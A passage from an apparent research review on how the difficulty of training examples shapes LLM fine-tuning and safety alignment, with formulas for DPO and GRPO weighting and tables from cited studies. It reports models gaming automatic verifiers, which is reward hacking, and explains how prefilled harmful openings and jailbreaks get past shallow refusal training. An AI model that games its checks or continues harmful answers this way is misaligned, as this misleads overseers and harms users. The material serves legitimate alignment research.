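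An imaginary model answers each prompt 64 times. It flatly refuses the lock question 50 times, gives sensible advice 12 times, such as calling a locksmith, and twice explains how to break in. It writes the scam message 48 times and refuses 16 times. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Score | Lock question | Scam request | Harder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (5 is hardest) | 4 | 1 | Lock |
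| Pass rate | 19% | 25% | Lock, by a little |
| Harmful rate | 3% | 75% | Scam |
| Rating gap between answers | 1 | 8 | Lock |
| Validation loss | 0.60 | 0.13 | Lock |
| Preference alignment margin | 0.12 | −0.40 | Scam |

The scam request has a high harmful rate but a low validation loss. Before training, the model usually gives a harmful answer when told to start with "Sure", but a few similar examples are enough to teach it not to. The lock question is the reverse. The model rarely answers it harmfully, but training on other examples barely helps it tell the better answer from the worse one. A developer who selects by harmful rate would train on the scam request and leave out the lock question, the one that could teach the model not to refuse too much.

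### What else differs between easy and hard examples

Even with a good difficulty score, easy and hard examples usually differ in more than difficulty. A hard example may simply have the wrong label. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to check two popular safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen answer is only the safer of two, and the model classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the rejected answer may only be less helpful, and the model classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. They removed such pairs before scoring difficulty. Had they kept them, a model that refused properly would have produced answers close to the safe "rejected" ones, and its margin would have been negative, so selecting the hardest pairs would have meant selecting pairs with reversed labels.

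Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could explain why the hardest pairs made their models less helpful. Performance still fell when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, so it is unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. A smaller share could still have been wrong. If a quarter had been, reversing all of them would have left three quarters wrong. Correcting only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model is a more convincing test, and it brought marginal gains. Kordi and colleagues checked questions by hand and found that five labels, less than 4%, were wrong in the hardest tenth of one mathematics dataset.

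Differences in answer length can also confound comparisons between hard and easy examples. Kordi and colleagues found that harder competition problems tended to have longer answers (a correlation of 0.56), while harder questions in a multi-subject exam set tended to have shorter ones (−0.28). In SFT, a longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from. If the hard examples have longer answers, a thousand of them may therefore provide much more training than a thousand easy ones, and a gain could come from the extra text rather than their difficulty.

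Hard and easy examples may also differ in variety. If the easy prompts all ask about fraud and the hard ones cover fraud, weapons and privacy, the hard set might generalize better because it covers more kinds of harm. A random sample of the same size is a useful control, since it will usually be more varied than a set from one end of the scale. Studies that compare only the hardest examples with the easiest lack this control.

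Finally, hard examples may help because they are more similar to the test. Both might be elaborate jailbreaks, for instance, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Researchers can check this by training one model on jailbreaks and another on plain requests, then testing both models on both types. If each does better on the type it trained on, similarity is a more likely explanation for the gain than difficulty.

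### Early claims for easy data and for hard data

The main studies of transfer between difficulty levels test whether a model can answer questions in subjects such as mathematics and science. None of those described below tests aspects of alignment such as refusal or honesty, and a model can get much better at competition mathematics and still be just as easy to talk into writing a scam message. The results are useful mainly as evidence of how training at one level of difficulty affects ability at another.

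In January 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, even on hard tests. They measured the share of the possible gain that easy data achieved:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on the hard test, after training on easy data, training on hard data or no training. If a model scores 50% with no training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training provides 80% of the gain from hard training. On four sets of questions, easy training gave Llama-2-70b, a raw pretrained model, between 70% and 100% of that gain. Hase and colleagues found similar results on school and college science questions for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

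Examples from lower grades helped less. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples achieved 74% of the gain and third-grade examples 57%. Third-grade questions are easier, but they also have less in common with college science, so either difference could explain the decline.

In the main experiments, "training" meant placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Hase and colleagues confirmed the pattern on most of the datasets by updating a small set of added parameters, but with only 160 examples. They concluded that easy examples probably drew out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. Earlier work had found that easy data was worse than hard data for training BERT, an older language model that had learned much less in pretraining.

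Hase and colleagues also pointed out that a fixed budget buys more easy data than hard data, because experts take longer to label hard questions. Experts also make more mistakes on them. When the researchers assumed that hard examples cost twice as much, easy data more often than not gave better results on the hard test for the same money. Easy data also gave better results on college science questions when 10% of its labels and 20% of the hard data's labels were wrong. This is a good reason for a developer to collect easy data, but it doesn't show that an easy example is more useful for training than an equally well-labelled hard one.

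Two months later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, separated the ability to solve problems from the ability to judge solutions. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five human-assigned difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. The best model solved 35.4% of a mixed test after SFT on all levels and 32.2% after SFT on only the easy problems. The gap was less than one percentage point when the training solutions were of lower quality.

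They then trained reward models on solutions to the easy problems and used them to choose among a solver's attempts. This improved accuracy most on the hard problems, which suggests that judging solutions carries over to harder problems better than producing them does. They also used such a reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. With only ChatGPT-written solutions to easy problems, that model reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for SFT on every level.

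However, almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. Accuracy on them rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems. Practising on hard problems didn't clearly help either. Repeated rounds of DPO reached the same 34.0% with easy problems alone, but only 29.2% when hard ones were included.

In August 2025, Pikus and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about which examples to choose. They sorted the 7,473 grade-school word problems in GSM8K by how often each of four instruction-tuned models solved them, then trained the models with GRPO on different tenths of the set. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test.

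| Base model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth gave the best results every time, but the large difference is between easy examples and everything else. The hardest tenth beat a random tenth by one to five points. Pikus and colleagues attribute the failure of easy examples to GRPO, under which a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts are correct and so receive the same reward. Llama, which started with much lower accuracy on these problems, still had something to learn from the easiest ones. Its gap between easy and hard data was under four points, compared with 22 to 31 for the other models. This is some evidence that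 a base model's strength affects how much the choice of difficulty matters, though Llama differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy.

In a second comparison, Pikus and colleagues trained a model either on the problems it had solved less than a quarter of the time or on an equal number that it had solved more often. Qwen3-4B reached 84% on GSM8K with the harder set, 68% with the easier set and 77% with the full pool.

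The paper's evidence about unfamiliar tests is much weaker. The Qwen3-4B models attempted 15 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The model trained on the hardest tenth solved six problems (40.0%), while the untrained model solved five (33.3%). The paper also reports gains on a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, but its training pool held only 125 puzzles, so a tenth of it was about 12 puzzles.

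Very small models may not benefit from hard examples at all. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained models with fewer than 3 billion parameters by GRPO and found that leaving out the hard problems maintained accuracy with about 45% of the training steps. Its explanation is that such models almost never solve the hard problems, so the reward gives them nothing to learn from.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because "hard" means something different in each. The hardest examples used by Pikus and colleagues were grade-school problems that a fairly capable model often got wrong. The easy examples used by Sun and colleagues were competition problems, which many people would find much harder. The methods also differ, since a solved example in a prompt shows the model what a good answer looks like even if the model could not have produced it, whereas GRPO depends on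 the model sometimes succeeding by itself.

### Transfer across ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement with a finer scale of difficulty based only on how models performed. They collected models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that had tested thousands of models on the same questions, and fitted the Rasch model to each of six datasets.

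| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

The difficulty estimates ranked the questions in almost exactly the same order when recalculated with a random quarter of the models. Two newer Qwen3 models, which were not used to make the estimates, also did worse on the questions rated harder.

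Human measures agreed poorly with this scale. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, and school grade was of little use. For example, the hardest tenth of ARC includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Large Llama and Qwen models got it wrong. The easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro includes a college question about which class of enzyme moves a nitrogen group between molecules. Sorting questions by school grade therefore does not reliably separate questions that are easy for models from hard ones.

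The researchers then divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on every bin by SFT. They tested each copy on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before training.

Training helped most on bins close to the training bin, and the benefit faded with distance in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins but did much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions than they were before training. ARC showed almost no transfer. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, but the Llama models mostly did not. Model size made little difference to the pattern, although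 larger models were more accurate throughout.

Kordi and colleagues believe that earlier studies overestimated transfer because their easy and hard groups overlapped. If Hase and colleagues' "easy" examples included many that models find hard, training on them meant training on a mixture of easy and hard examples. This is plausible, but the two experiments also use different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy data was nearly as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether either was better than no training. Both findings can be true if neither kind of data helps much.

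The experiment has other weaknesses. Most bins were small, with about 117 questions for ARC and 76 for MuSR, so transfer may have been weak partly because the models learned little. Training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model worse, so the team replaced them with correct model-written solutions. Models can write these more easily for problems within their ability, so the style of answers may have varied with difficulty. A model that already answers nearly all the easiest questions correctly has little room to improve on them, although that can't explain why some models got worse.

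The experiment used only one bin at a time for training, so it doesn't show which mixture is best. It suggests that training on one extreme is risky, and that a test of only hard questions can miss worse performance on easy ones. The same could be true of refusal, since a safety test with only sophisticated attacks would not show whether a model still handles plain requests properly.

### When difficulty hardly matters

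The difference between easy and hard examples almost disappeared with a different training method, on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model assesses every token of it. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students this way on about 8,000 easy problems from GSM8K or about 8,000 from the most difficult part of DeepMath, an advanced mathematics collection. The two groups' final average scores on six mathematics tests were within two points of each other.

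Whether the teacher could solve the problems also made little difference. Li and colleagues sampled four answers from the teacher to each problem in BigMath, a large collection. They trained students on 25,000 problems the teacher had solved every time, 25,000 it had never solved, or a random 25,000, and all three groups reached almost the same accuracy. Filtering by the student's own pass rate had little effect either. Leaving out only the problems the student always solved raised average accuracy from 41.4% to 42.0% for one student and from 52.4% to 52.8% for another.

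This is probably because the teacher's feedback does not depend on whether the final answer is right. In GRPO, a problem that the model never solves provides no useful reward, but in on-policy distillation the teacher can still correct the reasoning line by line. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems. Variety seemed to matter more than difficulty. Students trained on either extreme of difficulty generally did worse than those trained on the same number of problems from BigMath, which covers a wider range.

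## What a hard example does to a model, and when it fails to teach

Difficulty usually matters less in on-policy distillation than in other training methods. In DPO and GRPO, the size of an update depends on how the model currently handles the example, and in SFT it depends on the probability the model already assigns to each token of the target answer. A hard example can therefore change a model a lot or not at all.

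### How DPO weights a hard pair

In the DPO loss, the quantity inside the logistic function is the scaled margin:

$$m = \beta\, m(y_w) - \beta\, m(y_l)$$

It is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, so the slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

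$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front of it, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's weight. $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.12 at $m = 2$, 0.50 at $m = 0$ and 0.88 at $m = -2$, so a pair with a margin of −2 counts about seven times as much as one with a margin of 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

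At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, so hard and easy pairs get the same weight. Hard pairs get more weight only once the model has learned the easy ones. Suppose nine easy pairs have reached a margin of 4 and one hard pair is still at 0. Each easy pair then has a weight $\sigma(-m)$ of 0.018 and the hard pair has 0.5, about three quarters of the total. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives this concentration for a broader family of losses. A developer who removes the easy pairs in advance therefore does from the start what DPO would do later anyway. Neither approach distinguishes hard pairs from pairs with reversed labels, since both kinds keep a low margin and a high weight.

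A high weight also doesn't guarantee that the model improves on other prompts. *Margin Dynamics* gives an equation for this, which for ordinary DPO with very small steps is

$$\frac{d\Delta_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; g_j \cdot g_i$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the difference in log-probability between the two answers of pair $j$, $g_i$ is the gradient of that difference for training pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of training pairs. Pair $j$ can be a test pair that the model never trains on. Training on pair $i$ helps pair $j$ only if $g_j \cdot g_i$ is positive, meaning that changes that improve one also improve the other. A pair about tax fraud that is hard for the model gets a large weight and can dominate training, but if the changes it requires are unrelated to requests for weapons, it won't affect how the model handles those requests.

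### When GRPO has nothing to compare

GRPO needs a group of answers with different rewards. Suppose a reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the model's pass rate on a prompt is $p$. The average reward is $p$. Squaring a 0 or a 1 does not change it, so the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a pass/fail reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of success. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. All eight answers in a group get the same reward, and so provide no signal, with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

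| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that eight answers give no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 92% |

The same prompt can be nearly useless for a weak model and close to ideal for a strong one. If the weak model succeeds 1% of the time and the strong one 50%, the weak model learns nothing from 92% of its groups, compared with fewer than 1% for the strong model. The 85 per cent rule also implies that stronger learners need harder examples, but reward variance peaks at a pass rate of 50%, not 85%.

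Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of the update. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the group's standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

When $k$ of $G$ answers are right, dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives each right answer a value of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one a value of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The values of the right answers add up to $s$ after dividing by $G$, and those of the wrong answers to $-s$. The update is therefore $s$ times the difference between the average gradient for right answers and the average gradient for wrong ones. With four right answers out of eight, $s$ is 0.50, its maximum. With one it is 0.33, so a hard prompt that produces a single success still gets two thirds of the largest possible multiplier. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier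 would be $s^2$, and the hard prompt would get only 44% of the maximum.

They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured over 64 attempts per problem by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal on a typical attempt. Larger groups help, but slowly. A problem with a 5% pass rate needs 69 answers to give 95% of the signal it would give with unlimited answers, while a problem with a 50% pass rate needs 11. About 7% of the problems had no wrong answer in 64 attempts. About 4% had no correct one, and no group size is enough for a prompt that a model can never answer well.

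Pikus and colleagues measured how often training steps gave a usable signal, meaning that the model's answers differed in reward. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34.1% of steps on the hardest tenth of the problems and 3.7% on the easiest tenth. For the Llama model, which began with lower accuracy, the figures were 55.2% and 20.9%. Across all the runs, the share of usable steps explained about two thirds of the variation in improvement. It can't be the whole explanation, because for both Qwen3 models and Phi-4, a random tenth of GSM8K produced gains 3 to 11 percentage points larger than the medium tenth, despite giving slightly fewer usable steps. The random problems varied more in difficulty, which may also have mattered.

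When a model rarely succeeds on a hard prompt, how it succeeds also matters. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantage calculation ignores the content of the answer. A lone right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. If the model guessed the final number after faulty reasoning, GRPO strongly reinforces that reasoning. The same could happen with a harmful request if the judge accepted a garbled answer as a refusal.

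Hints can make a prompt useful for training even if the model can't solve it alone. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A method that gave the model hints during training but not during testing reached 99.5% on the hard problems. It accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run. These were enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems, which may not be true of real requests. Training directly on the reference that the hints came from, which contained systematic errors, reached only 12.8%.

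*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) used 98 real mathematics problems that its model had never solved. When the researchers added a simpler problem that required part of the same reasoning, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. This resembles the human experiments in which novices learned complex material better after a simplified version, but the simpler problem helps GRPO for a different reason, because it produces some successes for the algorithm to reinforce.

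### Shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong thing from examples that provide a good signal. Suppose a developer trains on 500 harmful requests, each of which contains "bomb", "steal" or "kill", and 500 harmless requests that contain none of these words. A model can get every example right either by recognizing harm or by refusing whenever it sees one of the words. The loss is the same either way, so training does not push a model that has learned the keyword rule toward recognizing harm. On new prompts, that model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but helps to write a scam message that contains none of the three words. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it works on the training data without capturing what the developer wanted.

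Suppose the developer adds 50 examples that break the keyword rule, some harmless requests with a keyword and others harmful requests without one. If the developer were using DPO, and the model had a margin of 2 on the old examples and −2 on the new ones, the new examples would make up less than 5% of the data but 27% of the total weight. The model could no longer reduce the loss much by following the keyword rule alone.

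The new examples help because they contradict the shortcut, but not every hard example does. A long, technical request about bombs might often get past a model's defences, but it still contains the word "bomb", so it doesn't contradict a shortcut based on that word. Hard examples can also introduce a new shortcut. If every hard prompt is a role-play and every role-play in the data is harmful, the model may learn to refuse role-play.

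Answer length is a common shortcut in preference data. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) studied a loss that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough, and reported a better length-controlled win rate. The paper hypothesizes that many easy pairs favour the longer answer, so the model soon learns them and later updates come from pairs it can't rank by length alone. It leaves the causal test to future work. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that, in mathematics, superficial features are enough to separate two very different answers, but a model has to attend to the step that went wrong when the rejected answer is nearly right.

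Difficulty can also encourage shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles and counted answers that satisfied the automatic checker without solving the puzzle as intended. These answers were concentrated in the medium and hard puzzles. An Olmo model began to produce them after extended reinforcement learning. If honest attempts at a hard problem nearly always fail, an answer that exploits the checker may be the only one sampled for that problem that gets a reward.

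*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows that a bad reward on one example can quickly worsen a model's answers to other problems. The researchers ran GRPO on a single example that gave a high reward to a final answer without any reasoning. Within 58 steps, the model had learned to leave out its reasoning on problems that needed it. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

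### Ambiguous and adversarial examples

Two older studies tested whether difficult examples make models less dependent on shortcuts. Both used much smaller language models, which they trained to classify text or find answers in a passage. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded how a model's answers changed as it passed through the training data several times. For each example, they took the probability that the model gave to the correct label after each pass. The average is the model's confidence, and the standard deviation is the variability:

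$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes and $p_e$ is the probability after pass $e$. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Examples with high variability are ambiguous, because the model's probability for the right label keeps rising and falling.

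They then trained new copies of the model, each on a third of the data. One dataset was WinoGrande, in which the model chooses the word that fits a gap in a sentence. The out-of-distribution test was a separately collected set of similar puzzles.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
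| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best OOD accuracy, but it beat training on the full dataset by only 1.6 points. The pattern was similar on other datasets. For example, models trained on the ambiguous third of a set of questions about Wikipedia passages scored 83.9% on an adversarial test, compared with 81.7% for models trained on the whole set and 78.3% for those trained on a random third.

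Hard examples alone were not enough. When the team trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it did no better than chance, though a random 17% still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones restored learning. Many hard-to-learn examples also had bad labels. The team trained a simple classifier to flag suspicious examples by the model's low confidence in them, then rechecked a sample by hand. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. These results suggest choosing examples on which the model's predictions waver over those it always gets wrong, and keeping some easy examples in the mix.

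Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested examples written to be hard. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either in the usual way or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. They trained models on equal numbers of questions from each condition.

Training on the adversarial questions helped on other adversarial questions. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT, another language model, beat one trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 9 percentage points on three such tests. But on a more varied set of 12 datasets, training on ordinary questions mostly worked better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. One exception among the RoBERTa results was DROP, another adversarially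 built dataset.

BERT did worse on a biomedical test after training on questions written to fool it, and worse still after training only on those that had succeeded. It answered 35.1% of the test questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after training on a random sample of workers' attempts to fool it, and 23.5% after training only on the successful attempts. The workers' choice of topics may explain part of this. The questions that fooled BERT included fewer about dates and people and more that required arithmetic, so the model practised a narrower set of skills. Results after training on the successful questions also varied a lot between runs, which suggests that training was unstable, as it was on small sets of ambiguous examples.

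Swayamdipta and colleagues selected their hard examples from an existing dataset, whereas Kaushik and colleagues paid people to look for a particular model's weaknesses. Developers collect much of their safety data in the second way, by asking testers to find prompts that make a model misbehave. Kaushik and colleagues' 2021 results suggest that training on such prompts may protect a model against similar attacks without making it more robust in general. Mixing the adversarial questions with 23,100 ordinary ones reduced the harm but did not always remove it.

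### Refusals a few tokens deep

Safety training can also produce a shortcut. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the same instructions harmfully. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1% without any further training, because the model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an opening.

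Safety training can therefore succeed on its own data by making the right opening more probable and changing little else. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained and raw models at each position in a harmful answer and found that they differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer when given its first few words, and the share of harmful answers rose from close to zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer.

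Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor reinforcement learning corrects this by itself. In SFT, people write responses that refuse from the first words, and they have no reason to write one that starts to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the concentration on early tokens by the size of the gradients. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In SFT, the gradient on the target token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a raw model begins an answer with "I cannot" only 5% of the time, the gradient on that opening is large.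 Once "I cannot" is in place, the model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so the gradients on later tokens are smaller.

Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that level, the push is still half its maximum, so this mechanism would weaken later updates but not eliminate them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests a second reason: early tokens influence the prediction of every later one, so parameters that affect the early tokens receive gradient from many parts of the loss.

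Harder prompts do not necessarily fix this problem. If a developer pairs sophisticated harmful requests with the usual refusals, the model may learn to open with a refusal in more situations, but it still gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made the models more robust to several common attacks. The target answer makes such an example hard, even if the prompt is simple. After a harmful opening, the model gives the refusal a low probability, so the gradient at that point is large.

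*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow refusal as a known property of today's models. It trained a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to reply, which spread the effect of training across the whole assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens. The order of training may matter too, since Kumar and colleagues found that their staged DPO made unsafe tokens much less probable than standard DPO did, even deep in the answer.

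### Harder examples need more data

The amount of training data may explain why some studies favour easy examples and others hard ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, first divided three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference solution, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained mathematics model, on each third by SFT. The table shows the model's accuracy on a mathematics test for the first two datasets and a general knowledge test for the third.

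| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

No single difficulty level was best throughout. The thirds are relative to each dataset, so an "easy" example in one may be as long as a "medium" one in another. A second test may help explain the mixed results. Removing the tenth of OpenR1-Math with the longest solutions raised accuracy with small training sets and lowered it with large ones. Removing the tenth with the shortest solutions had little effect with small sets and raised accuracy with large ones.

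They then varied difficulty and training-set size together. They divided about 3.2 million OpenMath examples into seven groups by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from one group at a time, and averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests. For a given number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. Adding examples of the same difficulty raised accuracy until it levelled off, which happened sooner for easy data. The best difficulty increased with the size of the training set, and the larger model benefited from a wider range of difficulties.

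Solution length is a questionable measure of difficulty, because examples in the longest group have at least 16 times as many tokens as those in the shortest. The extra text could explain part of the longer examples' advantage in large training sets, but not why they did badly in small ones. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with difficulty measured in two other ways, by the base model's average loss on the solution and by how often a much larger model failed the problem. With little data, the best results came from problems the larger model failed less than a quarter of the time. With more data, they came from problems it failed between a quarter and half of the time. The pattern also held for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and for science questions. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one definition of difficulty, although harder problems still tended to have longer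 solutions.

Pikus and colleagues got the best results from the hardest tenth of a small dataset, which seems to conflict with this finding, but they used GRPO. SFT trains the model on every example, including solutions it could never have produced itself. The hardest examples in a small SFT set may therefore do harm, whereas under GRPO they would provide no training signal.

### Controlled problems with known difficulty

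To control difficulty more precisely, Liu and colleagues generated word problems with a computer program. A typical problem gives the number of calculators in one backpack, defines other quantities in terms of it, and asks for the number of hole punchers in another. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at each level, from two to six operations to make a weaker base model and from two to eight to make a stronger one. They then fine-tuned each base model at a single level and tested it on 50 problems at every level from two to 20.

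The results matched those on real mathematics, and the best training difficulty was higher for the stronger base model. The comparison is useful because the two models have the same number of parameters and differ only in the practice they had, much like the novices and experts in the human research. The stronger model had practised on harder problems and on more of them, 14,000 in total compared with 10,000 for the weaker one.

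After fine-tuning on easy problems with six operations, the model improved on easy tests but got worse on hard ones. Fine-tuning on 5,000 problems with 14 operations made it worse at every level, including on problems it could solve before. Because the training loss had levelled off, the researchers think the model failed to generalize from so few hard examples, and that this also made it forget earlier abilities. With 10,000 examples, training on harder problems began to help on the harder tests.

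### The generalization gap and the extrapolation gap

Liu and colleagues explain both failures with a mathematical bound. It treats the base model as a draw from a probability distribution over parameters, $\pi_{\text{pre}}$, and the fine-tuned model as a draw from another, $\pi_{\text{train}}$. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

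$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\sqrt{\frac{K + 8 + 2.5\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n-1}} + C\,V$$

The square-root term bounds the generalization gap, which is how much worse the model does on new examples of the same kind than on those it trained on. $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi_{\text{train}}$ from $\pi_{\text{pre}}$, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its starting point. This bound rises with $K$ and falls as the number of training examples grows. The final term bounds the extrapolation gap, which is the extra loss from testing on a different kind of example. $V$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

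The proof has two steps. An existing theorem bounds the loss on new examples from the training distribution, which gives the square root. The loss never exceeds $C$, so moving from the training distribution to the test distribution can add at most $C$ times the distance between them.

The invented numbers below show how the two terms can make the best training difficulty depend on the model's strength. Suppose $C$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the test is hard, so the distance is 0.5 for easy training data and 0.2 for hard data. Fine-tuning moves a weak model by a KL of 500 on easy data and 2,000 on hard data. It moves a strong model by a quarter of the KL in each case. Each cell gives the generalization term plus the extrapolation term.

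| Base model and data | 1,000 examples | 16,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
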